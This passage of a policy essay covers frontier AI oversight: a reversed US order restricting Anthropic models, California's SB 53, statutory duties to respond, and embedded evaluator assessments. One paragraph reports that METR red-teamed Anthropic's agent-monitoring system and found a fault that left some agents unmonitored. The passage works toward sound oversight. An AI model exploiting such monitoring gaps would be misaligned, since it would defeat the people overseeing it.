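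Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies could not learn from them what would have prevented an order.

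CAISI is not known to have taken part in the decision, although the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic. No CAISI finding on Amazon's evidence is public. In January 2025, the administration had also rescinded a Biden-era order that directed the Commerce Department to collect companies' red-teaming results, which were another possible source of evidence.

The order was poorly matched to the reported danger. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the foreign nationals who lost access included people defending computer networks in allied countries. Keeping the evidence secret does not by itself make the order wrong, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers. A long assessment would also have been no use if officials had good reason to expect serious attacks within days.

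Testers could also have checked the main factual dispute, perhaps in a day or two, by giving Amazon's tasks to several other models. In the hospital model, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent three attacks a year if criminals had no alternative, but only 0.6 if 80% of them could switch to an equally capable model. At three extra attacks a year, a two-day delay would have led to an expected 0.016 attacks. Fable 5 would have had to cause about 180 a year for the delay to lead to one. Officials may have feared harm on that scale, but they have not said so.

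The case is decent evidence that a strong regulatory power works worse without a written assessment. The order was broad, the government largely undid it within three weeks, and outsiders still can't tell whether it prevented anything. But this is only one case, and a published assessment might not have changed the outcome if officials mainly wanted Anthropic to cooperate.

The Atlantic Council's article proposes that the Commerce Department restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding, which would reach the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing them. The article acknowledges that companies may tell CAISI less if what they say can lead to a restriction, so it recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on information that companies volunteer.

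The government's voluntary testing framework, which is still unpublished, was an obvious place for such rules. Conner noted in October that outsiders did not know who had access to the text or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Not knowing whether sharing is restricted is a problem for AISI and the AI Office, which both want to test American models. The June order had already shown how easily they could lose access. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos a few days before the order, and it then took months for the EU to test the model.

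### California's route from experts to a law

California offers a clearer path from a commission to a legal duty, although the experts gave policy advice rather than testing models. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He asked three experts to help write better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

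A California working group on frontier AI published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June and added that evidence of some dangers, including help for novices with biological and chemical weapons, had grown since the draft. The group took no position on any bill.

In July, Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, and cited the report as his guide. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The report's recommendations fared unevenly:

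| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices and tests | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Close |
| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Close |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protects mainly employees who work on safety risks | Partial |
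| Encourage outside evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators; no compulsory audit and no legal protection for researchers | Weak |
| Avoid relying on training compute alone | Combines 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties; yearly review of the definitions | Partial |

There is good evidence that legislators used the report. The law's opening findings name the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word, and Wiener added the disclosure and incident rules within weeks of the report's final version.

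But SB 1047 had already contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener didn't need the experts to suggest them. SB 53 itself included whistleblower protection in February, before the draft report appeared. At the 2024 Seoul summit, many companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks, which made a legal duty to do so easier for them to accept. The timing of the July changes may also be explained by the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which removed a good reason for California to wait.

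The working group probably did more to determine which ideas survived than to supply new ones. It favoured transparency, and the new bill left out the liability rules that had helped to defeat the old one. The group's advice also made a veto awkward, because Newsom would have been rejecting a bill based on recommendations from his own experts. The group was well placed to have this influence because Newsom, who had commissioned its advice, would also decide whether to sign the bill, and Wiener had a bill ready that could include its recommendations.

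Companies resisted audits more than disclosure, and an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030 was not enacted. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

### Laws that require an answer

Newsom could have ignored his working group without explaining himself. Two older laws do not leave officials that freedom.

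The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for what the department adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply.

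The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, an impressive rate for a body that can't enforce them. The duty to reply can't be the only reason, because the figure includes airlines, railways and manufacturers, which have no such duty. The recommendations also follow real crashes, often with deaths and a wrecked vehicle to examine, whereas most findings about frontier AI concern harm that has not happened yet. Even an important recommendation can go unadopted for decades. Around 1970, the board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

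Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, reports to Parliament every summer on the government's progress, and the government must respond by 15 October. The government does respond, but in 2019 the committee found that it had completed only one of the 25 main actions recommended a year earlier and had not even partly carried out ten.

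The second duty concerns carbon budgets, the legal limits on emissions over five-year periods. If the government sets a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommends, it must publish its reasons. It set the first six budgets in line with the committee's advice.

Part of the difference is that the law requires the government to choose a budget by a certain date, so the advice arrives when a decision is due. A recommendation to insulate more homes, by contrast, competes with everything else a department could do that year. The budgets were also easier to accept because the government sets them about 12 years ahead, and most of the ministers responsible will have left office by the time they apply.

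A duty to respond is most promising when it requires the regulator to make a decision. The AI Act could require the Commission to answer each alert from the Scientific Panel within, say, 20 working days by choosing an information request, an evaluation or no action, and to publish a short reason for its choice. Ninety days would be too long for frontier AI, because companies released new models in the 74 days between the Commission's August requests and its November questions.

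### Assessors inside the companies

Many of the risks that worry the AI Office now arise inside companies, before a model goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. One of the faults METR found had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack, but could not query the model involved.

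These assessments depended on the companies' goodwill. METR's public report on the Anthropic pilot describes no procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a serious fault. Charnock and colleagues recommend one with several levels:

1. The evaluators report to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety and accountable for the response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the company's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
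3. If that fails too, the most serious concerns go to a government body.

The first two levels are for companies to adopt now. The third would come later, because developers may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to the government. Companies would also publish which recommendations they accept, how they plan to carry them out, and why they decline the rest. This is similar to the Secretary of Transportation's duty, except that no law requires it.

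A board is a weak outside check because its members may know little about AI security and also have to think about the company's revenue. Warning a government body helps only if that body can act. In the EU, a warning from an embedded evaluator could lead the AI Office to open its own evaluation, and it could use the evaluator's notes to decide where to look. In the United States, CAISI could receive the same warning but could not order a fix.

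A voluntary agreement could set the conditions for using the third level in advance. For example, it might let evaluators go to the AI Office only if a fault could let a model reach outside systems and the company has left the fault unfixed for 14 days. A company that intends to fix such faults gives up little by agreeing. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep their whistleblowing rights, which would matter most where a company has accepted no outside level.

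### When answers become paperwork

A duty to respond can produce paperwork instead of decisions, as the climate committee's 25 actions show. Officials learn to write that they "agree in principle" or are "keeping the matter under review", and each reply takes time they could have spent on the problem. If an assessment of a frontier model contains 40 recommendations and each reply takes two days, the replies take 80 working days, or about two days for each member of the AI Office's safety team.

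The assessor could easily reduce the work of replying by marking the five findings that matter most. Only those would need a formal reply, which would cut the work to ten days. Marking them in advance also makes it harder for a regulator to mislead with its acceptance rate. Otherwise, a regulator that adopts eight trivial recommendations and rejects the two important ones can report that it accepted 80%.

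Vague replies need a different remedy. The transportation board classifies each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps a recommendation open until the board is satisfied or stops pursuing it. An AI regulator could do something similar by limiting its replies to "yes", "partly" and "no", and counting "under review" as "no" after the deadline. It could also give a date and a named official for anything it accepts, and pay the assessor for a day's work six months later to check what happened.

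Even a well-designed duty to respond can't make officials willing to act. In the train example, they held out for a long time while still replying to letters. But the duty makes a refusal more useful, because the regulator has to explain it publicly. If the hospital regulator declines to ask for identity checks because the tests included no defenders, the next assessor knows to add them. If the real reason is that a minister wants to avoid a dispute with the provider, the regulator has to admit that or give another reason, which the assessor can then test.
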